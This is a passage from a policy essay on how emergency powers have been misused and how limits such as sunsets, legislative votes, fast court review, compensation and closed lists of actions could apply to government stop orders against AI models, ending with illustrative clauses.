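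The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, is stricter. Signatories must define in advance which risks they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must send the AI Office any update to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, with a record of what changed and why. For each model, they must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. A signatory that cited a rival's weak safeguards to justify relaxing its own would have to defend this to the AI Office, which can demand more information. However, each company still writes its own standard, and it may show compliance with the AI Act in another way.

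### Restraint beyond the policy

A company can also be more cautious than its policy requires. After the February rewrite, readers asked Anthropic to clarify some of the wording, and in April Anthropic (2026) stated explicitly that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

Anthropic used that freedom on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks is meant to improve security and alignment, and no particular incident prompted it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced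 AI models to improve safety* (2026).

The company will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to require. If a new model advances the frontier, the company won't use it during that time for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Forecasters expect these steps to cause little delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock ran the group's model separately for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Both also estimate the effect of the longer wait in Amodei's proposal.

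| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Longer wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days later, for a wait of 60 days |

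The training delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait has more effect because it applies again to each new generation of models, though researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress, while Anthropic has promised only an experiment. He also thinks the underlying model of AI progress slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. Both sets of figures depend on this model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

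Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", given that US companies are close to one another and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had likened Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing to 50 km/h. After Amodei's new essay, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

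The forecasts estimate only how much later powerful AI arrives. Six weeks of security work could matter far more than a three-day delay if it stops someone from stealing the weights, but outsiders could judge that only if Anthropic published what the work achieved.

The delay shows that a company can hold back without a rival doing the same, and it may not have cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it gives little reason to think that investors punish every delay.

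Anthropic will judge its own progress and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would probably bar the company from claiming to observe the 14-day wait while ignoring it. But unless Anthropic adds the wait to its published framework, it could openly abandon the experiment at any time without breaking that law.

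## How emergency powers have been misused

Governments have used emergency powers for much longer than AI companies have had safety policies, so we know far more about how those powers go wrong. Officials may keep a power after the danger has passed, stretch it beyond what lawmakers intended, use it for an unrelated purpose, or turn it into ordinary law. Acting too late or not at all can do just as much damage.

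### Emergencies that nobody ends

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including the banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. According to Little, this led Congress to pass the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and required presidents to renew any later emergency every year. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that a president must also specify which statutes he will use, and that Congress can end an emergency itself.

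Presidents now routinely renew most emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 still active. Counts differ, partly because presidents neither renewed nor formally ended a few emergencies, such as the one for the 2009 flu pandemic.

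The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after militants took American hostages in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981. President Trump extended the emergency into its 48th year in The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries were still carrying out their January 1981 agreements.

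Some renewals suggest that nobody seriously asks whether the emergency continues. In 2003 President Bush declared an emergency to protect a development fund for Iraq. A 2014 order ended its main provisions, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency, most recently in May 2026. A separate emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of the timing of the notices, but the president renewed it anyway.

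Most of these emergencies support sanctions against particular governments or groups, and a sanction can still be useful after 20 years. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) finds surprisingly little abuse of the powers before 2019. The greater risk is that officials can use an old declaration to do something new. In September 2026, Trump renewed for the 25th year in a row the emergency declared after the attacks of September 2001, according to *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026). In 2017, he had expanded the powers used under that emergency so that the Air Force could recall retired pilots to ease a shortage.

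Legislators sometimes let an emergency continue indefinitely because it is convenient. Congress repeatedly let the main export control statute expire, and presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring emergencies, most recently in August 2001. In 2018 Congress passed a permanent replacement, the law that Commerce used against Anthropic, but Trump still renewed the 2001 emergency in August 2025.

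### Tariffs under an emergency statute

Goitein identifies 2019 as the turning point in how presidents used emergency powers. That year Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall, although there was no sudden crisis at the border. Both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

U.S. presidents declared an average of about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025). The Brennan Center lists 11 from the first 17 months of Trump's second term. Two sets of tariffs based on some of these declarations led to a major court ruling on emergency powers.

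The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "regulate" imports to deal with an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. No president had used it to impose tariffs before 2025. On 1 February that year, Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing illicit drugs. On 2 April he declared a second emergency over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner. His declaration described the deficits as "large and persistent", which is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that the threat be unusual.

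The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs by six votes to three on 20 February 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning:

- "Regulate" does not usually include taxing, and the government could not name any other statute in which it does.
- The clause contains eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and none of them lets a president raise revenue.
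- The same clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that a tariff is an ordinary way to control imports, and that Congress had passed the statute soon after courts read similar wording to allow charges on imports. This is a serious argument, so officials were not simply ignoring a clear text. Officials who stretch a law usually rely on a word that could plausibly mean more than lawmakers intended.

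The ruling came more than a year after Trump announced the first tariffs. Lower courts had ruled against him in 2025 but left the tariffs in place while the government appealed. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposed the tariffs, estimates that they cost the average household $1,000 in 2025. The decision did not end the trade emergency, because the majority decided only what the statute permits. Trump renewed that emergency on 24 March, a month after the ruling.

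### Border expulsions under a health order

On 20 March 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a 1944 public health law to stop migrants without valid documents from entering the country. Border agents could expel them within hours, usually without letting them apply for asylum. By the time the policy ended on 11 May 2023, agents had carried out about 2.8 million expulsions. That total counts many people more than once, because they tried to cross again after being expelled.

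The official purpose was to keep Covid from spreading in crowded border stations. This was plausible in March 2020, when there was no vaccine and agents had little room to keep people apart. But the order did not apply to US citizens or most travellers with valid documents, who could carry the virus just as easily. The *New York Times* reported that, before the pandemic, Stephen Miller, the White House adviser behind much of Trump's immigration policy, had looked for ways to use the same health powers at the border.

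The CDC's experts doubted the medical case for the order. Martin Cetron, who ran the agency's quarantine division, refused to sign it and told congressional investigators that it had not come from the agency's specialists. Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's second most senior official, told them that most of the evidence at the time did not support it. The agency's director signed it after pressure from the White House.

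President Biden kept the policy for more than two years, although he exempted children travelling alone. In April 2022 the CDC concluded that the order was no longer necessary and planned to end it in May. A group of states, worried mainly about how many migrants would arrive without the order, sued, and a federal judge in Louisiana kept it in force. When the states reached the Supreme Court that December, Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". The court still left the order in place while it considered the states' request to defend it.

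An emergency power that is used for a second purpose can outlast its original purpose, because the people who benefit from the second use will defend it. Singapore's police gained a use for contact-tracing data that was unrelated to health. An official who knows that the stated reason for a power is weak also has no incentive to collect evidence that would expose it.

### France's state of emergency

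France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, while attackers linked to Islamic State were killing 130 people in and around Paris. A 1955 law let the authorities search homes and place people under house arrest without a judge's approval. Parliament extended the emergency six times, partly because of further attacks, including one in Nice that killed 86 people. It ended on 1 November 2017.

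Police carried out more than 4,000 searches and placed more than 400 people under house arrest. In the first three months, over 3,000 searches led to only a handful of terrorism investigations. That doesn't prove the searches were useless, because a search might deter an attack even if it doesn't lead to a prosecution. The authorities also confined about two dozen climate activists before the Paris climate summit, arguing that officers who had to police protests could not concentrate on terrorism. But it is hard to see how confining the activists did much to stop terrorists.

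President Macron signed a counter-terrorism law two days before the emergency ended. It put softer versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could restrict a suspect's movements to a town or city, close places of worship that promoted terrorism, and set up security zones. Searches now needed a judge's permission. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent.

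There is a good argument for doing this: a legislature should deal with a decades-long threat through permanent rules it has debated, and the French law did give judges a larger role. But people may compare the new law with the emergency instead of with the law before it. A power to confine someone to a city sounds moderate after two years of house arrests, though it might have seemed extreme in October 2015.

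### What the pandemic data show

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, tried to measure how often governments abused emergency measures during Covid. Its researchers examined 144 countries and looked for seven kinds of violation:

- discrimination against particular groups;
- breaches of rights that governments may never suspend, such as the ban on torture;
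- abusive enforcement, such as police violence;
- measures without a time limit;
- limits on the legislature;
- official disinformation about the virus;
- restrictions on the media.

Researchers graded violations by severity, generally on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (major), and combined the scores into an index. A lawful lockdown with an end date did not count as a violation, however strict it was.

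V-Dem's 2021 report on the state of democracy found major violations in 9 democracies and moderate ones in another 23. It also found major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies, for a total of 87 of the 144 countries. About a third of the countries had emergency measures without a time limit.

In *Pandemic backsliding* (2021), Amanda Edgell and three colleagues from the project used the data to test whether governments that broke democratic standards saved more lives. They found no link between worse violations and lower death rates. This weakens the claim that governments had to censor journalists or sideline parliament to control the virus.

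The study cannot show what would have happened in the same country without the violations. A government facing a terrible outbreak might panic and commit more of them, which could hide any benefit. But governments that censor the press probably undercount deaths too, which should make their records look better than they were. The absence of any visible benefit is therefore stronger evidence that the violations didn't help. The study provides little evidence about whether emergency measures themselves saved lives, because many strict measures broke no democratic standard. Its results support limiting emergency powers but don't give governments a reason to avoid using them.

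### Powers used too late

In the United States, a faulty Covid test and emergency rules that kept other laboratories from replacing it delayed testing for most of February 2020. The delay came from caution and poor procedure, not from any attempt to gain power.

On 4 February the health secretary declared that the outbreak justified emergency use of unapproved tests, and the FDA authorised the CDC's test the same day. State laboratories received the kits and within days found that many gave unreliable results. The CDC later blamed contamination and a flaw in the test's design.

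Hospital and university laboratories could have filled the gap. The FDA normally let them develop and use their own tests without its approval. After the emergency declaration, however, it required them to get an Emergency Use Authorization for any coronavirus test. The declaration was supposed to speed things up, but it made the rules stricter for some of the laboratories best able to help.

At the University of Washington, the virologist Alex Greninger emailed an application to the FDA, then learned he also had to send a copy by post. The agency asked him to check that his test didn't react to the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, but he had trouble getting samples of them. The Seattle Flu Study had thousands of nasal swabs but no permission to test them for the new virus. Its researchers eventually tested them anyway, and on 25 February they found an infected teenager who had not travelled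 abroad.

The FDA let state laboratories drop the faulty part of the CDC's test on 26 February. On 29 February it allowed qualified laboratories to use their own tests once they had checked them, and to apply for authorisation within 15 business days. By then the CDC's published count of people tested was below 500. South Korea had met with test makers in late January and authorised its first commercial test on 4 February. By 29 February it had tested more than 60,000 people.

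If infections doubled every five days, an undetected cluster would grow about 18-fold during a three-week delay. Nobody can calculate how many deaths the delay caused, because tests save lives only if officials act on the results, and many American officials were slow to act even on what they knew. South Korea also had more experience, since a MERS outbreak in 2015 had led it to change its rules on emergency tests. Still, the delay left the United States unable to see where the virus was spreading when it was easiest to contain.

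The FDA had a reason for requiring authorisation, since a bad test can send infectious people back to work. Its later experience with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, supports that concern. In March the agency let companies sell these tests without first reviewing the evidence. Many poor tests reached the market, and the FDA tightened the rules in May. Two senior FDA officials later called the March policy flawed.

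Officials could have done better from the start by letting qualified laboratories begin testing immediately, requiring them to send in their data within days, and stopping any test that failed. South Korea's authorities checked the tests against one another while people were already using them. An agency that fears only wrongly granting permission may miss this option, because refusing looks safe when nobody counts the people harmed by waiting.

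Wrongly using emergency powers is also easier for others to correct than wrongly failing to use them. A toy company and a wine importer could sue over the tariffs, and the courts eventually ruled for them. A person who caught Covid in February 2020 because nobody had tested a coworker would almost certainly never know it, and would have no order to challenge. Records of abuse therefore make emergency powers look more dangerous, compared with inaction, than they are.

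### Which mistakes are likelier with AI

Secret evidence makes it easier for officials to stretch a power or use it for another purpose. In the border case, congressional investigators could question CDC scientists and compare their views with the official reason. But outsiders had no government assessment of the Fable 5 bypass to check. Jessica Tillipman criticizes the federal testing process because even developers can't contest its results.

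The small number of frontier developers makes unequal treatment easier. Tariffs affected thousands of importers, any of which might sue, but the June letter went to one company, and critics said the government had singled it out. A company that expects to need the government's approval again may also prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did, and leave a small customer to sue.

Officials may also want to buy the product they are regulating, which makes their motives hard to judge. The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's security concern about Anthropic was genuine. A government that depends on a model might also hesitate to shut it down when it should.

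Alan Rozenshtein fears that emergency powers over AI would become permanent, because the danger from AI may have no clear end. The national emergency declared after the September 11 attacks is still being renewed 25 years later, and the latest renewal cited a "continuing and immediate threat." The same wording could justify renewing an AI emergency every year, because someone will always be able to attack with AI.

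The June order lasted only 18 days, which is some evidence that not every AI restriction will drag on. But Anthropic had lawyers, industry allies and a product many people missed, and its promise to give the government earlier access outlasted the order. If the Center for American Progress is right that the voluntary process now works as a licence, an emergency measure can become part of normal regulation without even the parliamentary debate that France had.

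Stretching existing laws is the most immediate risk in the United States, because officials still lack one written to stop a dangerous model. The tariff ruling could make judges more sceptical when officials claim a large new power under an old statute. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the principle that such a power needs clear authorisation from Congress, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. The Commerce Department's claim that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export could fail under either approach, but only if a court heard a case before officials withdrew the order.

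### Calling AI a national emergency

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency and that Congress must act immediately. He cited risks to jobs, privacy, democracy and the future of humanity. Gioino (2026) replied in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency.

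That reply is correct, but Sanders was mainly asking Congress to pass an ordinary law. His bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The bill has not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

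Sanders also expected critics to call him an alarmist, and answered that the experts' fears may be misplaced but "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This is a reasonable attitude towards a small chance of an irreversible disaster, but it doesn't establish whether a pause would prevent the disaster or what would be lost by pausing. A president could also use the same sentence to justify almost any order. Kevin Frazier's warning about using emergency powers before an emergency happens applies much more strongly to a presidential declaration than to a bill that Congress can debate and amend.

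A formal declaration might also fit the problem badly. It would give the president only powers that Congress has already enacted, and the economic powers behind most declarations require a threat largely from abroad. Officials could cite foreign hackers who use American models to justify using those powers, but they would have more difficulty justifying their use against a risk that arises inside an American laboratory, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

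A president may not need to declare a new emergency to use emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks, because one over malicious cyber activity has been in force since April 2015. The Brennan Center lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, among the orders that amended that emergency.

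## Limits that keep exceptions temporary and narrow

Lawmakers have tried many ways to keep emergency powers temporary and narrow. The more successful ones usually end a power unless someone outside the office that uses it agrees to extend it. The U.S. national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, by contrast, has lasted since 2015 partly because the president can renew it each year without anyone else's approval.

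### Sunsets

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. How well this works depends mainly on who can renew the power and how hard it is to renew.

In November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs, Britain passed a terrorism law whose powers were to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or rewriting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act, however, ended on schedule in March 2022, two years after it passed. By then vaccines had made Covid much less dangerous. No comparable event marked the end of terrorism, and the danger from AI will probably lack a clear end too.

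A sunset clause can force a useful debate even if it mostly fails. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance provisions, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. But when the remaining powers came up for renewal in 2015, opponents used the deadline to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

A strict time limit can also end a useful emergency measure. Pennsylvania allows an unusually direct comparison because one emergency there ran under two different rules. Governor Tom Wolf declared a disaster over opioid overdoses in January 2018 and renewed it every 90 days, more than a dozen times. In May 2021, voters amended the state constitution so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Legislative leaders declined to extend the opioid declaration, and it lapsed in August. Overdoses were still killing thousands of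 Pennsylvanians a year, so the emergency ended because the rule had changed.

These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often sunset clauses work. They do suggest that an end date does little to limit a power if the official who holds it can also extend it.

### What Congress lost in 1983

The original National Emergencies Act let Congress end an emergency with a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president can't veto. Lawfare's *The Supreme Court's Contribution to the Confrontation Over Emergency Powers* explains that Congress insisted on this because a president would inevitably veto an ordinary law ending their own emergency. Senators couldn't filibuster the resolution either, because the act required a vote after three days, according to Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026).

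Congress lost this check in an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him stay. A statute allowed either house of Congress to overrule such decisions, and the House did so for Chadha and five others. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha*, the House acted without debate or a recorded vote, and without sending its resolution to the Senate or the president.

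In June 1983 the court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president. The emergency act's concurrent resolution had to pass both houses but was not presented to the president. Hundreds of other statutes contained similar provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha*.

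In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. As POGO's *Congressional Oversight, the Executive, and the Legacy of INS v. Chadha* sets out, an emergency now ends only if the president ends it or fails to renew it, or if a joint resolution becomes law. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

Manne and Weinberger report in *Trust the Process* that in 2019 the House voted 245–182 to end the border wall emergency and the Senate agreed by 59–41. Under the 1976 rule, the Senate's vote on 14 March would have ended the emergency. But President Trump vetoed the resolution, and at the same turnout an override would have needed 40 more votes in the House and eight more in the Senate. Congress passed a second resolution, and he vetoed that too. Weitzman (2021) reports that Trump moved $3.6 billion from 127 military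 construction projects to the wall in 2019, and took another $7.2 billion from the Pentagon's budget in 2020.

The act still has quick deadlines. LegBranch's *The National Emergencies Act of 1976* notes that if the houses pass different versions of a resolution, their negotiators have six days to report and the houses then have six days to vote. A quick vote doesn't help much, though, if the president can veto the result. The act also requires both houses to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for more than 40 years neither house held such a vote.

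Congress could get around *Chadha* by reversing the default. A statute can provide that an emergency lapses after 30 days unless both houses approve it, as the proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would. The president would then need Congress's support to continue the emergency and could not keep it in force with a veto.

Canada already requires its government to ask both houses of parliament to confirm an emergency within seven sitting days of declaring it, and an emergency over public disorder lasts at most 30 days unless extended. In February 2022 the government declared such an emergency in response to truckers who were blockading Ottawa. The House of Commons approved it by 185–151. The government ended the emergency after nine days, while the Senate was still debating it. Police had cleared most of the protesters by then, so the coming Senate vote may not have been the reason.

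### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman's proposal makes approval harder each time. His percentages would work like this in the US Senate:

| Stage | Length | Support needed | Senators who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| President acts alone | A week or two | None | None |
| First approval | About two months | Majority | 51 |
| First renewal | Two months | 60% | 41 |
| Second renewal | Two months | 70% | 31 |
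| Every later renewal | Two months | 80% | 21 |

Today, 34 senators can keep an emergency going by upholding the president's veto. Under Ackerman's plan, 21 senators could end an emergency after about six months, so the president would have to keep persuading the other party. The government could declare an emergency only after an actual attack. Minority parties would get special access to information about how officials were using the powers, and innocent people detained by police would receive compensation.

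South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A simple majority can extend a state of emergency once, for up to three months, and later extensions need 60%. Covid didn't test this rule because the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote. The minister did so more than 20 times.

Tribe and Gudridge make several objections to the plan:

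- Ackerman is vague about the powers themselves. He often assumes that mass detention would be the main one, but elsewhere the list seems open-ended.
- Six months isn't short. If a major attack happened every five years, the country would spend a tenth of its time in an emergency.
- Having an emergency label makes it hard not to use it. After an attack that killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it didn't qualify.
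- Much of the work that prevents attacks, such as translating and comparing information, is dull and permanent. They call the plan "broad where it needs to be narrow".
- Treating emergencies as separate from ordinary law encourages courts to forget past abuses instead of learning from them.

Better drafting could fix the vagueness. The point about permanent work is harder to answer and applies strongly to AI, because testing models and watching for incidents have to continue even when there is no emergency. Waiting for an actual attack would also be too late for many AI risks.

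Requiring a larger majority at each renewal suits a broad national declaration better than an order against one model. A company with the support of 21 senators could get a dangerous model back online, and legislators would struggle to judge the technical evidence. For a stop order, lawmakers could instead require more proof at each renewal. Officials might first act on a credible report, but after two weeks they would have to show that the flaw can still be exploited and that other models don't provide the same help.

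### Courts and second signatures

Even a fast court ruling can come too late. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 March a judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, 23 days after the formal designation. The June export order lasted only 18 days, and The Next Web reported that Legion LegalTech sued on the eleventh day. A judge working at the March pace would not have ruled before the order ended.

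Judges also need the evidence early. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the designation in August, it called the government's record "slim". If the government had to file its record within days, a judge could see such a weakness much sooner.

A short deadline for court review isn't enough. French administrative judges have 48 hours to rule on urgent claims that officials are violating a basic freedom. Climate activists under house arrest used this procedure in 2015, and the highest administrative court upheld the confinement of seven of them the day before the Paris climate summit ended. In an AI case, a judge would need a technical adviser with security clearance to avoid simply accepting the official account.

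Requiring a second person's approval can be faster than a full hearing. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, a minister can issue an urgent surveillance warrant alone, but it ends unless an independent judicial commissioner approves it within three working days. A commissioner who refuses can order officials to destroy what they collected. An AI law could use nearly the same procedure.

But the second person has to be independent. The US health secretary and the drug regulator's commissioner both play a part in emergency authorisations, but both answer to the president. Having both involved did not prevent the hydroxychloroquine mistake. S&P Global reported that the June order did not even go through an interagency review. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the homeland security secretary consult two other officials, but the secretary could ignore their advice.

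### Published reasons and closed lists

When a government publishes its reasons for an emergency order, outsiders can check whether the emergency is real and other companies can learn how to avoid the same treatment. Just Security noted that the government had published neither the June order nor its reasons or legal basis. The public learned the stated reason three days later, when Reuters saw a copy of the letter and the Miami Herald (2026) carried the story. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the order, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work on "protocols and standards". Axios noted that he did not explain the phrase, so other developers couldn't tell what would have satisfied him. The Ivanti directive avoided this problem by stating what agencies had to do to reconnect.

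A closed list of permitted measures limits what officials may do even in a real emergency. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling shows that courts can enforce such a list, because the majority refused to read a power to tax into a statute that listed other measures. The list in the U.S. House of Representatives bill, however, is open. An order "may include" suspending accounts or shutting a model down but isn't limited to these steps, so the secretary could try to order something unlisted, such as retraining.

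The British amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), has the same weakness. It would let regulations allow officials to close premises, turn off systems, or "take any other action necessary to control the risk". Officials could use these powers even if they only believed that an operator might be about to break the rules.

### Compensation and deletion

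Compensation makes officials consider the cost of an order and can make the people affected more willing to cooperate. Britain paid farmers more than £1 billion for animals slaughtered during the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak. Farmers who expect payment have less reason to hide sick animals, though generous valuations made the scheme more expensive than necessary. Paying an AI developer for every stop order would reward careless safeguards. The developer's customers have a stronger claim to compensation, because they had no control over those safeguards.

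Exceptions that relax rules need to include compensation for people harmed by untested products. The United States has a fund for injuries from emergency drugs and vaccines, but people have only a year to file a claim. By late 2025, the fund had paid fewer than 100 of more than 13,000 Covid claims. Many claimants may not have been injured by the product, but so few payments do little to reassure people who are asked to accept an untested one.

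Deletion keeps officials from using emergency data for something else later. But Article 46's duty to discard outputs after a refusal could destroy evidence of harm, as in the flood example. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires companies to preserve operating records, which may include users' conversations, but sets no date for deleting them. A law could solve both problems by letting only investigators open the records and requiring deletion after the review.

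### Review and rehearsals

Canada's Emergencies Act requires an inquiry after every emergency, with a report to parliament within 360 days. After the Ottawa blockade, Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, but acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree. In January 2024, a federal judge ruled that the government had not met it. An inquiry can bring out evidence that ministers would not have volunteered, though it may not settle whether an emergency was lawful. But the government refused to show Rouleau the legal advice it had relied on.

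Rehearsals reveal problems while mistakes still do little harm. In 2016 British officials practised for an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and found that the country was not ready for one. They had not finished fixing the problems when Covid arrived, so someone also needs to check that the problems found in an exercise get fixed.

Britain is now preparing for AI incidents without giving itself a power to stop models. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a version of the shutdown amendment in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. That argument is good for chatbots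 anyone can reach from abroad, but much weaker if the attack is running in a British data centre.

In a statement to Parliament in October, the minister for AI announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government proposed its own amendment, which would help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This should improve later reviews, but without the power to stop an agent, the team may have to rely on the operator's cooperation.

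### Five AI measures compared

The table compares the June order, three proposals and the EU's exception for early use. California's entries rely on officials' November recommendations, which leave most of these questions to legislation.

| Safeguard | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment | California's plan | Article 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End date | None | None | None | Not settled | "Limited period", no maximum |
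| Legislature | No role | Receives a report | Receives a report; debate expected | Not settled | No role |
| Fast court review | No | Named court, no deadline | High Court, no deadline | Not settled | No special route |
| Second decision-maker | None | Two officials consulted | None | Not settled | Commission and other states can object |
| Reasons | Private letter | To Congress | To Parliament within 7 days | Not settled | To the Commission and other states |
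| Closed list of actions | One measure, applied worldwide | No | No | Not settled | Early use of one system |
| Compensation | None | None | High Court may order it | Not settled | None |
| Deletion | None | None; records preserved | None | Not settled | Outputs discarded after a refusal |
| Independent review afterwards | None | None | None | Not settled | Commission decides if there is an objection |
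| Rehearsals | None | None | Regular exercises | Companies show they can shut down | None |

None of the four finished texts sets a maximum number of days. The British amendment has the most safeguards, but it gives operators less protection than Computer Weekly reported. It requires written notice only after officials have used their enforcement powers, and the right to go to the High Court comes with that notice. An operator that obeys the original order might therefore have no special right to challenge it.

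### Secrecy, speed and precision

Publishing the reasons for an emergency order can help attackers, because people will start looking for a serious bypass once officials announce that a model has one. But officials can usually publish the kind of danger, the evidence standard and the conditions for lifting the order without explaining the method. The developer and a judge should see the full reasons, including the method.

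Review delays officials less if they can act first and a judge checks the order soon afterwards. But a mistaken order still does damage until the judge rules. In the earlier invented example, stopping a model costs $1 billion a month, or about $33 million a day. A ruling in 5 days instead of 23 would save about $600 million each time officials stopped a model by mistake.

A precise trigger is harder to abuse but may not cover a danger that nobody foresaw. Legislators can also include a vaguer trigger and make orders based on it expire sooner. An order based on a listed danger might last two weeks, while one based on "another danger of similar gravity" might last three days. If the danger is real, officials can use those three days to collect evidence or ask the legislature for a new law.

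### Two illustrative clauses

The clauses below show how these safeguards could fit together. The numbers are judgements, and other reasonable choices are possible. A stop-order clause might let one named minister act within these limits:

| Limit | Rule | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Government testers reproduce a listed danger and compare the model with 3 others | Testers can do this overnight, and it shows whether attackers have substitutes |
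| Unlisted danger | 72 hours, with no renewal | Long enough to run tests, too short to replace the main rule |
| Actions | 4 only: suspend accounts, disable a capability, restrict users, suspend the model | All four are reversible |
| Second approval | An independent judge agrees within 24 hours, or the order ends | The order starts at once, but a bad one costs a day |
| Reasons | Public summary within 3 days | The June letter reached reporters that quickly anyway |
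| Court ruling | Within 7 days of a challenge | A prompt challenge gets an answer before the order expires |
| Length | 14 days, with 2 renewals on new evidence; after 42 days, only a new law can continue it | One renewal would have covered the 18 days in June, and the second allows for a harder repair |
| Compensation | Up to $100,000 per customer if a court cancels the order | Helps a small firm switch models without insuring large firms' profits |
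| Review | Independent public report within 120 days of the end | One model should take less time than Canada's national inquiry |
| Deletion | User data deleted after 180 days | Leaves 60 days after the report for legal claims |
| Rehearsals | 2 a year | Models and staff change too quickly for a yearly exercise |

The clause would also have to bar officials from using export controls or another broad statute against the same danger.

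For early deployment, a clause could let a hospital or rescue service use a tool before its checks are complete:

| Limit | Rule | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The checks need at least 14 more days, and no adequate alternative exists | A shorter delay rarely justifies a separate procedure |
| Evidence | An independent test on 300 recent local cases | If the tool gets 10% wrong, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points |
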